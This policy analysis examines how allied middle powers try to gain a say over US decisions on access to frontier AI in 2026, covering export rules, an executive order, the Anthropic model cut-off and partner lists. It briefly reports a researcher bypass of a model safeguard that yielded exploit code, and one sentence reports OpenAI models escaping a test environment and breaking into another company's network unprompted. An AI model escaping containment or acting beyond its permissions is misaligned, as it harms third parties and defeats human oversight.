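# How allied middle powers seek a say over access to frontier AI

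## Who decides which countries get frontier AI

The most capable artificial intelligence systems come from a handful of companies, most of them American. Businesses, public services and armed forces in other countries use these systems over the internet, on terms the companies set. In 2026 the US government also began to take part in deciding which models companies could release, when, and to whom. In June it ordered one company to block all foreign nationals, including citizens of allied countries, from using its two newest models. Countries that depend on American AI and have no equivalent of their own therefore have a practical reason to want a say in such decisions before the US government makes them.

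Most of these countries are middle powers. A middle power is a state with substantial wealth, industry and institutions that does not control the development of frontier AI. A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability at the time. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* uses much the same definition. It puts three American developers (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) clearly in the lead, and counts Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI among the others building frontier models.

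Britain, France and South Korea fit the definition awkwardly. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but an American company owns it, and the British government has no ownership stake that would let it control where DeepMind's models go. France has its own developers, the best known of which is Mistral, and so does South Korea, but their models trail the leading ones. All three countries still count as middle powers because none of them can decide who gets a frontier model.

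Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI models. During training, the developer's computers process enormous amounts of data and adjust the model's numerical parameters, or weights, until it performs well. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. To control AI, a government can restrict the sale of chips, forbid the transfer of the weights (which are a very large file), or restrict who may send requests to a model that stays in an American data centre. The United States has tried all three since January 2025.

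### What access and voice consist of

"Access" covers several quite different arrangements, and a country can have one of them without the others.

- A public product, which anyone with an account can use through a website or an app.
- A programming interface, through which a customer's own software sends requests to the model automatically. A bank or a sales platform may depend on a model this way without its staff ever seeing it.
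- Early access for vetted defenders. The developer gives selected organisations a model with fewer safeguards, or gives it to them sooner, so that they can find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before attackers have similar tools.
- Government or classified use, which runs from pre-release testing by a public body to military and intelligence work on secure networks.

Voice, meaning a say in decisions, is separate from access. In its weakest form, an allied government is only informed of what Washington has decided or is about to decide. A government that is consulted can give its opinion before the decision, though Washington may ignore it. A standing seat is a recognised, recurring right to be consulted before decisions. A minister's phone call that changes an outcome doesn't amount to a seat, because nobody is obliged to take the next call. A veto means the decision cannot go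 ahead without the ally's consent, and no ally has one over the release of an American model.

On 11 June 2026, a software firm in Sydney had about the same access to Anthropic's best public model as a firm in Chicago. Australia had no say in whether that would still be true on 13 June.

### The 2025 diffusion rule

Washington first sorted countries by their access to AI through limits on chip exports. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or diffusion rule, which divided countries into three groups. The United States and eighteen close allies and partners, among them Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and South Korea, could buy advanced AI chips almost freely. Most of the world, including the UAE, faced a cap on how many chips each country could import. China,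 Russia and other states under a US arms embargo could get essentially none. The rule also put export controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models.

The department acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind most US controls on commercial technology with military uses. It issued an interim final rule, which an agency adopts before taking comments, so foreign governments could formally object only after it had ranked countries. A government in the capped group could still raise its country's limit by signing an agreement with the United States on export controls and technology security.

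The Trump administration announced the ranking's repeal in May 2025, days before companies had to comply, saying the rule "stifled American innovation", as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* recounts. The Commerce Department also said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by relegating them to a second tier. The administration promised a replacement. *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, a briefing by the law firm Jenner & Block, listed a stricter worldwide licensing system without tiers among the possibilities.

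The repeal removed a cap on the UAE, but Australia and Norway lost a favourable rank in a public regulation that their diplomats could cite. The repeal also removed the export classification that would have covered model weights, so when Commerce wanted to restrict a model a year later, it had to use a different tool.

### Project Glasswing and Executive Order 14409

A company made the next decision about who could have a frontier model. In April 2026 Anthropic, a San Francisco developer, announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security holes in software. Anthropic considered it too risky to distribute widely and, Fortune (2026) reported, shared it with a limited group of companies and institutions. The law firm HSF Kramer puts the number at a few dozen, made up of cybersecurity vendors, large technology companies and the US government. Anthropic named the arrangement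 Project Glasswing. The model reportedly found flaws in widely used systems that human researchers had missed for decades, which explains why defenders wanted it and why Anthropic hesitated to sell it.

Anthropic chose the members itself, and its only authority to do so came from owning the model. The members included organisations outside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) refers to the programme's "domestic and international partners". In the spring of 2026, an allied government that wanted Mythos for its banks or its cyber agency knew to ask Anthropic, though it had no right to an answer.

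That began to change on 2 June, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Most of the order deals with defending American computer networks. Section 3, which covers new models, directs the Treasury, the Department of War (through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency) to take the lead in building two things within sixty days.

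A classified benchmark measures what AI models can do in cyber operations, and the director of the NSA uses it to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Under a separate voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether a model in development counts as covered. The developer can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early to protect critical infrastructure.

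The effect is that the US government gets access first, trusted partners next and everyone else after that. The order doesn't set the length of the partners' head start. A separate clause on access to cyber tools, including covered models where appropriate, mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which suggests who might deserve help. The order neither mentions foreign governments, as partners or as parties to consult, nor excludes them. An ally that ends up last can't use the order to challenge its place, because the order disclaims any right enforceable against the United States.

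The President cited his general constitutional and statutory authority, not a particular act of Congress. Just Security pointed out that without a statute, the administration could not lawfully have made the scheme compulsory, and courts would quickly have stopped an attempt. The order itself disclaims any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how a voluntary scheme could fall short. Major developers might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might prove narrow, or 30 days might not be long enough to find the problems. The same briefing describes a presidential memorandum of 5 June, issued the same week as the order, that tells the national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff.

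### The June 2026 cut-off

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported. Fable 5 was for the public and had safeguards against hacking and sensitive biological questions. Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards lifted and went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Both were tested before launch. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, were among those that had spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable's safeguards. A person close to the company told Reuters that the US government had approved the release, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military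 intelligence*.

Then researchers at Amazon found a way around a safeguard in Fable 5. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Their report reached the government. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordering it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals. Fortune (2026) cites a source familiar with the company as saying that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in calls with senior officials that the bypass was narrow, but failed to persuade them.

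The order named no countries. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) noted that it covered nationals of allied states and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Its terms did not restrict American customers, but Anthropic switched both models off for everyone within hours because it had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time.

This was hard because the rule depended on citizenship rather than location. It covered a Canadian in Boston and exempted an American in Toronto. A company can roughly block internet traffic by country, but an email address and a payment card do not establish citizenship. Programming interfaces made the problem worse because Anthropic could see a customer's software but not who was using it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explained to the law firm's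 clients that their internal tools, coding environments or automated agents might be passing requests from foreign staff to the model without anyone having decided that they should.

This may not protect anyone a second time. HSF Kramer points out that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy so it can collect data on citizenship and nationality. If developers can identify users by nationality, a future order could cut off foreigners without affecting Americans. That would probably be worse for allies, because in June American companies lost access to the models too, which gave them a strong reason to press for a quick end to the cutoff.

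Commerce improvised the legal basis. It used an "is informed" letter, with which its Bureau of Industry and Security can tell a single company, confidentially, that it now needs a licence to export something. According to Lawfare, these letters are attractive because they bind at once and avoid the public notice and comment that a general rule involves. Lutnick relied on a provision of the 2018 Act about interim controls on emerging technology and on section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations, which covers military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. The letter did not identify the military-intelligence use that worried the department, and it restricted every person who was neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, so it could cut off users in allied countries, such as a Dutch hospital.

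Most of the Harvard Law Review essay concerns a deeper problem, which is that it is unclear whether using a model counts as an export at all. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States legally counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But a Fable user receives only answers, not weights or source code, and Commerce has treated ordinary cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. The government's best reply is probably that access slowly leaks the technology through distillation, in which a rival sends a model vast numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The essay responds that an engineer can, with a lot of work, reconstruct a program's source code from the compiled version that a computer runs, yet the regulations do not treat handing over the compiled version as a deemed export. It concludes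 that the order's basis was "novel and uncertain", but not that the order was plainly unlawful.

Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress also had doubts. In a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026), they asked Lutnick whether his department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act sets out for emerging technologies, and who in the administration could decide to restore access. On 23 June Legion, a legal technology company, sued over its Canadian teams' loss of access to the models.

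Access came back in stages. On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it could again supply Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* quotes the terms, which also covered those organisations' foreign employees. An Australian engineer at an American firm in the annex could therefore use the model, but Australia's cyber agency could not unless it was also in the annex. Anthropic described the recipients as US organisations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the loss of access had stunted the cyber capabilities of allies around the world.

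Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access to Mythos 5 for its remaining Glasswing partners, including the international ones. Anthropic had also promised US agencies more early access to new models, staff to work alongside their evaluators, and computing power for their research. Lutnick kept the "right to reevaluate and adjust the scope of license requirements", according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026).

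None of these accounts describes an allied government speaking to Commerce before the order went out. The company itself had only 90 minutes' notice, which left allies little opportunity. Britain knew about the model early because AISI had examined Fable's safeguards before launch, but that gave it no part in the decision to withdraw the model.

### GPT-5.6 and the partner lists

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, but only for a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. The company had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities beforehand, and wrote, "At their request, we are starting with a limited preview." Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this bad news and said that OpenAI had planned to open access to everyone. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch,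 according to the Center for American Progress.

OpenAI formally made the decision here, at the government's request. Its announcement cited no legal authority for that request. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), written the same day, described the recipients as a small set of US companies. An allied government that objected would have had no order or official decision to contest, because the company had chosen to do what its own government asked.

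In July the administration reportedly moved closer to choosing the recipients itself. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cites a CNBC report that the partner lists for Glasswing and for Daybreak, OpenAI's similar programme, would now need explicit government approval. CNBC attributed this to two people familiar with the matter, one of whom connected it to Gold Eagle, a new government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. A White House official denied it, telling CNBC that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily. If CNBC's sources are right, an ally that asks a developer for access, as it could in April, now also needs Washington's approval.

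### The August framework

The companies helped write the framework that the June order called for. By 1 July they were negotiating with the administration over benchmarks, timelines and who could have access, according to The News International's *White House prepares voluntary standards for advanced AI releases* (2026), which cited the Financial Times. Fortune (2026), citing Politico, reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft and sent in edits later that month. There is no comparable report of an allied government seeing the draft.

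The administration announced in early August that it had finished its AI framework, and showed it to invited companies at staff-level meetings on 4 August. It did not plan to publish the text. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government could qualify as a trusted partner. The European Union declined to comment to Axios, and Britain did not reply.

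Trusted partners on the White House's whitelist get the most advanced models before the public does. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership as among the most sought-after in corporate America, and its title indicates that the programme was poorly understood. An ally that wants its power companies or banks on the list has no published criteria to meet. In the largest change since the diffusion rule, the 2026 system selects organisations privately, whereas the United States ranked countries publicly in 2025. A country's standing as an ally may or may not count in its organisations' favour.

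The White House's framework for testing AI models was still unpublished on 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Later that month, the White House wanted to review new models before the UK AI Security Institute did, according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. On 13 October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework had still not appeared and that outsiders could not say whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. As of December, its status has not been confirmed since then.

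### Security, and licensing without public rules

The case for restricting access starts with what these models can do. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model behind a set of safeguards, and Anthropic accepts that no developer can make safeguards perfect. Lutnick warned in his letter of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models or obtain them through others. In July, during an internal evaluation, OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into another company's network without instructions to do so. Five Democratic senators otherwise critical of the administration cited that incident as a reason the government "cannot be passive".

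This is less convincing as a justification for the order of 12 June. Anthropic tested the Amazon findings on other models, and all of them, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic also says the Commerce Department's own testing centre agreed that the safeguards were extremely strong. The general argument for some government power to stop a dangerous release still holds, and Anthropic supports such a power if it rests on a statute and a transparent process.

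Critics object that the United States now has a licensing system without the public rules that normally come with one. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that no single step amounts to a licence but that the steps together do, because a company that has seen what happened to Anthropic will comply when it receives a request. The Foundation for American Innovation, on the right, called the June order a de facto involuntary licensing regime when Trump signed it. The White House says the scheme is voluntary, and the text of the order supports this. Just Security expects that courts would stop a compulsory scheme, but they can do so only if somebody brings a case. Anthropic negotiated instead and got its models back in eighteen days. HSF Kramer suggests that other companies consider doing the same.

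Public rules would help allies, who could at least read them and object. But the people demanding such rules have mostly sought them for other groups. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), organisations from Public Citizen to Americans for Prosperity asked for publication on behalf of the American public, Congress and smaller developers. The four House members asked Lutnick twelve questions, none about allies. In the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), the senators did ask, in the eighth of their nine questions, how the administration would avoid disrupting access for "allied and partner-nation users".

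## What a country loses when it is left out

A country that is left out can lose timely access to frontier AI, a say in the rules of access, or both. Its hospitals, banks and cyber agency may get a new model late or not at all. Its government may have no part in writing the rules, and may learn how they treat its people only when a company announces them.

Britain had no say over its access to Fable 5. AISI had tested the model's safeguards before release, yet it lost access on 12 June like everybody else. The Economist's *Australia locked out of Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* noted in the days that followed that the order made no exception even for the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. When Fable 5 came back on 1 July, British and Australian users again had the same access as American users, but neither government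 had gained a right to be consulted about any future order.

It is rarer for a country to have a say without access, and the events of June are only a weak example. The United States Studies Centre, a research institute at the University of Sydney, wrote that Britain was reportedly lobbying for a list of approved countries, and that leaders had raised the matter on the sidelines of the Group of Seven summit. Their agencies could not use the models at the time, and the leaders could reach the people responsible only after the decision had been made. A stronger example would be an ally that helps write a rule giving security agencies each new model first, and accepts that its own companies will wait.

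Most countries lack a say over frontier AI, whether or not they have access to the models. Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, an opinion essay for Time, argues that the world outside the two leading countries has little influence over how developers build and test AI or how governments regulate it. This part of the loss is hard to measure because it depends on what a government would have changed if it had been consulted. Helen Toner of Georgetown University told The Economist that Washington could not keep a rule like the June order for long, since American AI companies employ so many foreigners. An allied official could have made that point on 11 June and asked for an exemption for AISI, but nobody knows whether the Commerce Department would have listened.

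### Australia's wait for Mythos Preview

Late access is easier to document. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it to the US and British governments and about fifty organisations, most of them American, according to Information Age's *Anthropic gives Mythos AI to Australia's cyber defenders*. Australia was not included. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the addition of about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries. Australian agencies and companies were among them. They had waited 56 days, and they waited longer in practice because each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use the model. The June order came ten days after the expansion was announced.

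While Australia waited for access, Anthropic told Australians about the model but didn't let them use it. Insurance Business' *Australia gets AI tool too dangerous for public release* reported that the company briefed the Reserve Bank, the Treasury and 170 people from organisations that Australia classes as nationally significant, such as banks, supermarkets, transport companies and health providers. A briefing may help a bank decide which systems to repair first, but its engineers still can't use the model to check their own code.

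Officials were calm in public. A government spokesperson said Australia was working with companies like Anthropic to learn about emerging vulnerabilities, and the central banks of Australia and New Zealand said they were monitoring the release, according to The Star's *Australia working with Anthropic over cybersecurity vulnerabilities* (2026). People outside government were more worried. Six days into the wait, the Australian Financial Review's *Anthropic Mythos AI Cybersecurity Tool Leaves Australia Exposed Without Access, Expert Says* (2026) reported one security expert's warning that Australia was in a dangerous position. Ziffer's *Major US firms granted access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), for ABC News, reported that Anthropic had left out Australian banks and power providers.

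The available figures describe what the members of Project Glasswing gained. By 2 June the early partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. In a single release of its Firefox browser, Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos had found. Australians benefited too, because they receive the same Firefox updates as Americans. The wait mattered for software that no Glasswing member was checking, such as a bank's own code or a state government's payment system. None of these accounts gives the number of flaws in such software, or identifies a break-in during those 56 days that Mythos would have prevented.

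The damage may also have been limited. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, reviewed the evidence on 30 April, still without access to the model. It drew on AISI's tests, in which Mythos sometimes completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that no one was defending. The model often got stuck where the network was divided into zones, particularly between office computers and industrial equipment. The directorate concluded that ordinary defences still worked when organisations set them up properly. It advised organisations to patch quickly, expose fewer systems and rehearse for a breach, none of which requires a frontier model.

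### What stopped in June 2026

The June cut-off ended access to models that people abroad were already using. Hyland-Wood, Perrin and Guihot, three academics at Queensland University of Technology, wrote that researchers, clinicians and analysts in Australia lost access with no warning and no backup plan. They named no hospital or laboratory whose work stopped. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few organisations can have come to depend on it. The order also did not cover Anthropic's older models.

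Australian universities, agencies and health systems have built American models into their daily work, assuming that access will last. If Washington withdrew a model that a hospital had relied on for a year, patients would have to wait while staff replaced it, tested the replacement and retrained people.

Some Mythos users lost more access than others. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026), citing a Bloomberg story, reports that some early testers kept Mythos Preview, the older restricted model. The two firms that confirmed this, Dragos and Cisco, are American. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost its access. The Economist therefore slightly overstated the loss when it wrote that the permissions many allies had spent months securing for government departments, banks and companies "evaporated overnight". When the Commerce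 Department began to restore Mythos 5 on 26 June, it started with more than 100 US companies and institutions, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026). Foreign defenders were thus without the model for longer than many American ones, but no one has published a count of the scans they abandoned or the flaws they left open.

Officials and professionals mostly made predictions. Richard Marles, the Australian defence minister, called the controls "teething problems". A former British intelligence official told The Economist that spy agencies would probably regain Mythos and that private firms might find it harder. Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, expected every country to start asking what it would need for sovereignty in AI. Katie Moussouris, an authority on software vulnerabilities, had read the Amazon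 paper behind the order. She said the techniques in it mainly helped defenders, so a fix that blocked them would make the model worse at defence.

Marles was about right on Fable 5, which returned in under three weeks, but less so on Mythos 5, which Anthropic's international partners were still waiting for when the controls ended.

### A worked example of delay

Invented numbers help to show how a delay in access could turn into harm. Suppose a model can find 600 exploitable flaws in the software a country uses, and the country patches all of them on the day it gets the model. Until that day attackers look for the same flaws on their own. Each week they find 0.5% of those that are still unpatched and that they have not already found. After *w* weeks they have found

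600 × (1 − 0.995^*w*).

A 60-day delay (about 8.6 weeks) exposes about 25 flaws, and a 26-week delay exposes about 73. Two variations show that the result is sensitive to both starting numbers.

| Assumption | Exposed after 60 days | Exposed after 26 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 600 flaws, attackers find 0.5% a week | 25 | 73 |
| Software makers abroad fix 500 of the flaws at the start, leaving 100 | 4 | 12 |
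| 600 flaws, attackers have better tools and find 5% a week | 213 | 442 |

In the middle row, the country is a free rider because companies with early access repair the software it uses in common with the rest of the world. Only its local systems stay exposed. A country should fear the outcome in the bottom row if attackers get a comparable model before its defenders do.

The example is simplified. It counts every flaw equally, although one flaw in a payment network can matter more than fifty in office software. An attacker who finds a flaw may still fail to exploit it, and a well-divided network may stop an intruder who gets in. The country could also find some of the 600 flaws with other tools, which would shrink the loss. Most importantly, patching 600 flaws takes time. Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking, disclosing and repairing what models like Mythos find, so a country with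 too few engineers would stay exposed for months after it got access. A published patch can also show attackers where the flaw was, which increases the risk to anyone slow to install it.

### How much exclusion costs in four possible futures

What a country loses by being left out also depends on how AI develops. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, 2026), published in October by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, describes four scenarios: Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage. They differ in whether progress at the frontier is fast or slow, and whether the frontier premium, the practical advantage of the best models over open or cheaper ones, is large or small.

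In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the premium is large. One or a few companies build systems that others can't easily copy. More compute brings large gains, and developers learn to prevent distillation. Washington then has the means to restrict the best models, and a motive to do so, because their military and cyber abilities far exceed those of Mythos. Allied government agencies might get some access, but the public would get very little. Exclusion does the most harm in this scenario, because an excluded country starts out behind and falls further behind with each new model, in its economy as well as its defences.

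Readers can infer where the other three scenarios belong from their names, and can use the two variables to estimate what an excluded country would lose in each.

- **Slow progress and a large premium (Tiered Access).** The excluded country lacks something valuable, but the gap stays about the same from year to year. It can plan around the gap and has time to bargain. The cost is high and fairly predictable.
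- **Fast progress and a small premium (Transform or Die).** Good substitutes appear soon after each frontier model, so losing one American supplier does limited harm. A country would lose more if its companies and ministries were slow to change how they work. Security is an exception, because even a few weeks can matter when abilities change quickly.
- **Slow progress and a small premium (Adopt for Advantage).** Exclusion costs least. Everyone has access to roughly the same tools, and countries gain by using them well.

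In the worked example, the premium determines how many of the 600 flaws an open model would miss. The next batch of 600 arrives sooner if progress is faster.

The two variables aren't independent, as Winter-Levy and co-authors acknowledge. If progress comes from spending ever more on compute, it will tend both to be fast and to favour the leading country. They also see the events of June as the beginnings of Chokepoint World's restrictions. But those restrictions show only that Washington was willing to limit access, not that the premium is large, since a government may well restrict a model that others will match within months.

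*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026), an analysis of the AI market written for European policymakers, uses different variables, namely whether models become interchangeable and how much money a company needs to enter the market. In one future, Generic AI, costs fall and many companies catch up, so models are not a chokepoint. A US order like the one in June would then be mostly a nuisance, since customers would switch to another supplier. In the opposite future, Big AI, each generation needs more computing power, data and capital than the last, and only the largest companies can keep up. Gahntz considers the market's structure unsettled, which is a good reason for a government not to plan around a single forecast.

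### Whether open-weight models are good enough

Many people think access to the best closed models is much less urgent because their advantage over open-weight models is already small. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone with suitable computers can download and run it. No foreign government can switch off a copy that is already running in Melbourne or Rotterdam. If open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed ones, a country might reasonably accept the lag and save its diplomatic effort for something else.

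Most work doesn't need the best model. Wired-Gov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026), a reprinted commentary from the Royal United Services Institute in London, argues that a model close to the best is enough for the overwhelming majority of uses, from manufacturing to healthcare and shipping. It makes an exception for some military tasks, where milliseconds can matter. Similarly, the think tank ORF Middle East considers Chinese open-weight models sufficient for most business workloads, at a fraction of the American price. In August, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) found that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. In *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026), the competition economist Cristina Caffarra ridicules the idea that Europe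 will be finished in five years unless it begs for frontier models.

Estimates of the gap have come down to a few months, though they vary with the method.

- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days that open-weight models took to reach scores that closed ones had reached earlier. On 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.
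- A Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models four months behind and found them drastically cheaper to use, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.
- The Economist, in June, thought China was probably about a year behind.

A lag in days doesn't show how much better the best model is. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis (Franzen, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, 2026). By early December, Kimi trailed the top closed models on the same index by 11 to 12 points (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026). Three months can be a long time when progress is fast. The choice of test also matters. Cloutier and colleagues warn against judging every generation of models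 by one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark reflects the abilities that interested its creators at the time.

Those who think access is essential reply that "good enough" depends on what the other side has. An accountant needs a model that does the accounts correctly, and gains little from a better one. But a network defender has to find a hole before the attacker does, and a software company has to match rivals whose engineers may have a better tool. The United States Studies Centre applies this argument to finding malware and supporting troops on the battlefield, and wants allies to have the best models for both with the least delay. Senator Mark Warner has given a second-hand account of the stakes, saying the head of the NSA told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours.

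The Australian Signals Directorate's April review said researchers had already shown that cheap open-weight models could reproduce many of Mythos's techniques for finding vulnerabilities. Defenders shut out of Glasswing could therefore still use many of these techniques, but so could attackers, and the directorate warned that it was no longer safe to assume attackers would lag the frontier by many months. A defender with only an open model has the same tools as the attacker and loses the head start that Glasswing was meant to provide.

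Putting Raschka's figures into the worked example shows what that head start might be worth. If defenders had to wait 93 days for an open model that found the same 600 flaws, attackers would find about 39 of them first. If their government ruled out Chinese models and they waited 177 days for an American one, the number would be about 71. These estimates assume that a model that has caught up on a general index has also caught up at finding flaws, which may be too pessimistic given the directorate's evidence. They also keep the attackers' rate at 0.5% a week, which is probably too low.

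The economic version of the reply is more speculative. In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, the Carnegie fellow argues that once frontier AI becomes a core input to the economy, the countries that own it will keep pulling further ahead. The Economist describes one way this could happen, in which models might learn to write better versions of themselves and the leader's advantage could become unassailable. So far, open models have not fallen steadily behind as this argument would predict. But the last twelve months can't rule out a future jump, and a country that waits for proof may have little left to bargain with.

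Even the case for concentrating on adoption depends partly on access. Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in fitting AI into their governments and economies. They have frontier AI in mind, and a country that excels at adoption still cannot use a model that Washington has withheld.

For translation, drafting, customer service, routine programming and most of the work in factories and clinics, an open model a few months old will usually do, provided the country has the computers and staff to run it. For these uses, a cut-off would mainly mean spending time and money on switching. The loss would be more serious for searching critical systems for flaws, for some military and intelligence work, and for industries where a slightly better model decides who wins a contract. People doing this work are a small part of any economy,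 but many of them keep its banks, power grid and hospitals running. An ally with limited bargaining power would do better to use it to seek guaranteed early access for them than to get every citizen the newest chatbot on the same day as the Americans.

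## What an ally can offer: compute, energy and other inputs

An ally that wants guaranteed early access for its network defenders has to give American AI companies or the US government a reason to grant it. The companies want computing power, electricity, customers and data, while the government wants secure supplies of chips and minerals, and an advantage over China. An offer that appeals to one may not appeal to the other. For example, a new data centre near Melbourne might help Anthropic serve its customers without giving the US Commerce Secretary a reason to contact the Australian government before signing an order.

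Leverage is the ability to change another party's decision because that party would lose something by refusing. Plenty of useful things don't provide it. Four tests help to pick out those that do:

1. How much do the United States or its AI companies need the input?
2. How fast could they replace it?
3. Can the ally's government withhold it?
4. What would withholding it cost the ally?

The more the United States needs an input, and the longer it would take to replace, the more it would lose if an ally withheld it. Whether anyone would believe a threat to withhold it depends on the ally's power to do so and on how much the ally itself would lose. An ally rarely has to state the threat, and would usually be unwise to, but both sides know these facts when they negotiate.

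### Chokepoints and weaponised interdependence

Liberal scholars of international relations have long argued that trade makes countries depend on each other, so a state that coerces its partners also hurts itself. Farrell and Newman (2019) replied that money, information and goods tend to pass through a few hubs in global networks, and that a state with legal authority over a hub can use it against everyone who relies on it. They call this weaponised interdependence. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines it as exploiting a position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others.

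A state can use a hub to collect information about whoever passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or to cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect. When the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, many of the penalties applied to foreign firms, including some with no American presence. The penalties worked largely because the United States is important to the global financial network. European governments protested, to little effect.

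A government can use its authority over a hub only if it has the laws and agencies to do so. In 2019, Farrell and Newman judged that Washington could make internet companies hand over information but had no institutions for making them cut other countries off. Seven years later, the Commerce Department did something close to this with one letter to Anthropic. In financial messaging, Farrell and Newman found that the United States could cut others off only if its allies agreed, because the allies shared authority over the hub. An ally would like to repeat that arrangement in AI.

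A chokepoint is a stage of a supply chain that few suppliers control and that is slow or costly to replace. Several allies have one, but the United States has authority over more chokepoints than any of them and can respond to pressure at one by applying pressure at another.

### Why AI companies need capacity abroad

Anton Leicht, a Carnegie fellow, told 80,000 Hours that the leading developers face an "inference crunch", meaning they have too few computers to meet demand for their models. Each new customer adds requests that the developer has to serve as they arrive.

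Electricity is a large part of the problem. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie study of where companies build data centres, cites an estimate that AI will need more than 100 gigawatts worldwide by 2030. The US grid has about 1,250 gigawatts of generating capacity. In 2023, connecting a new power source to that grid took five years on average, up from less than two in the early 2000s. Voters are also turning against data centres. Legislators in Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma have proposed bills to block new ones, and some counties already have moratoriums.

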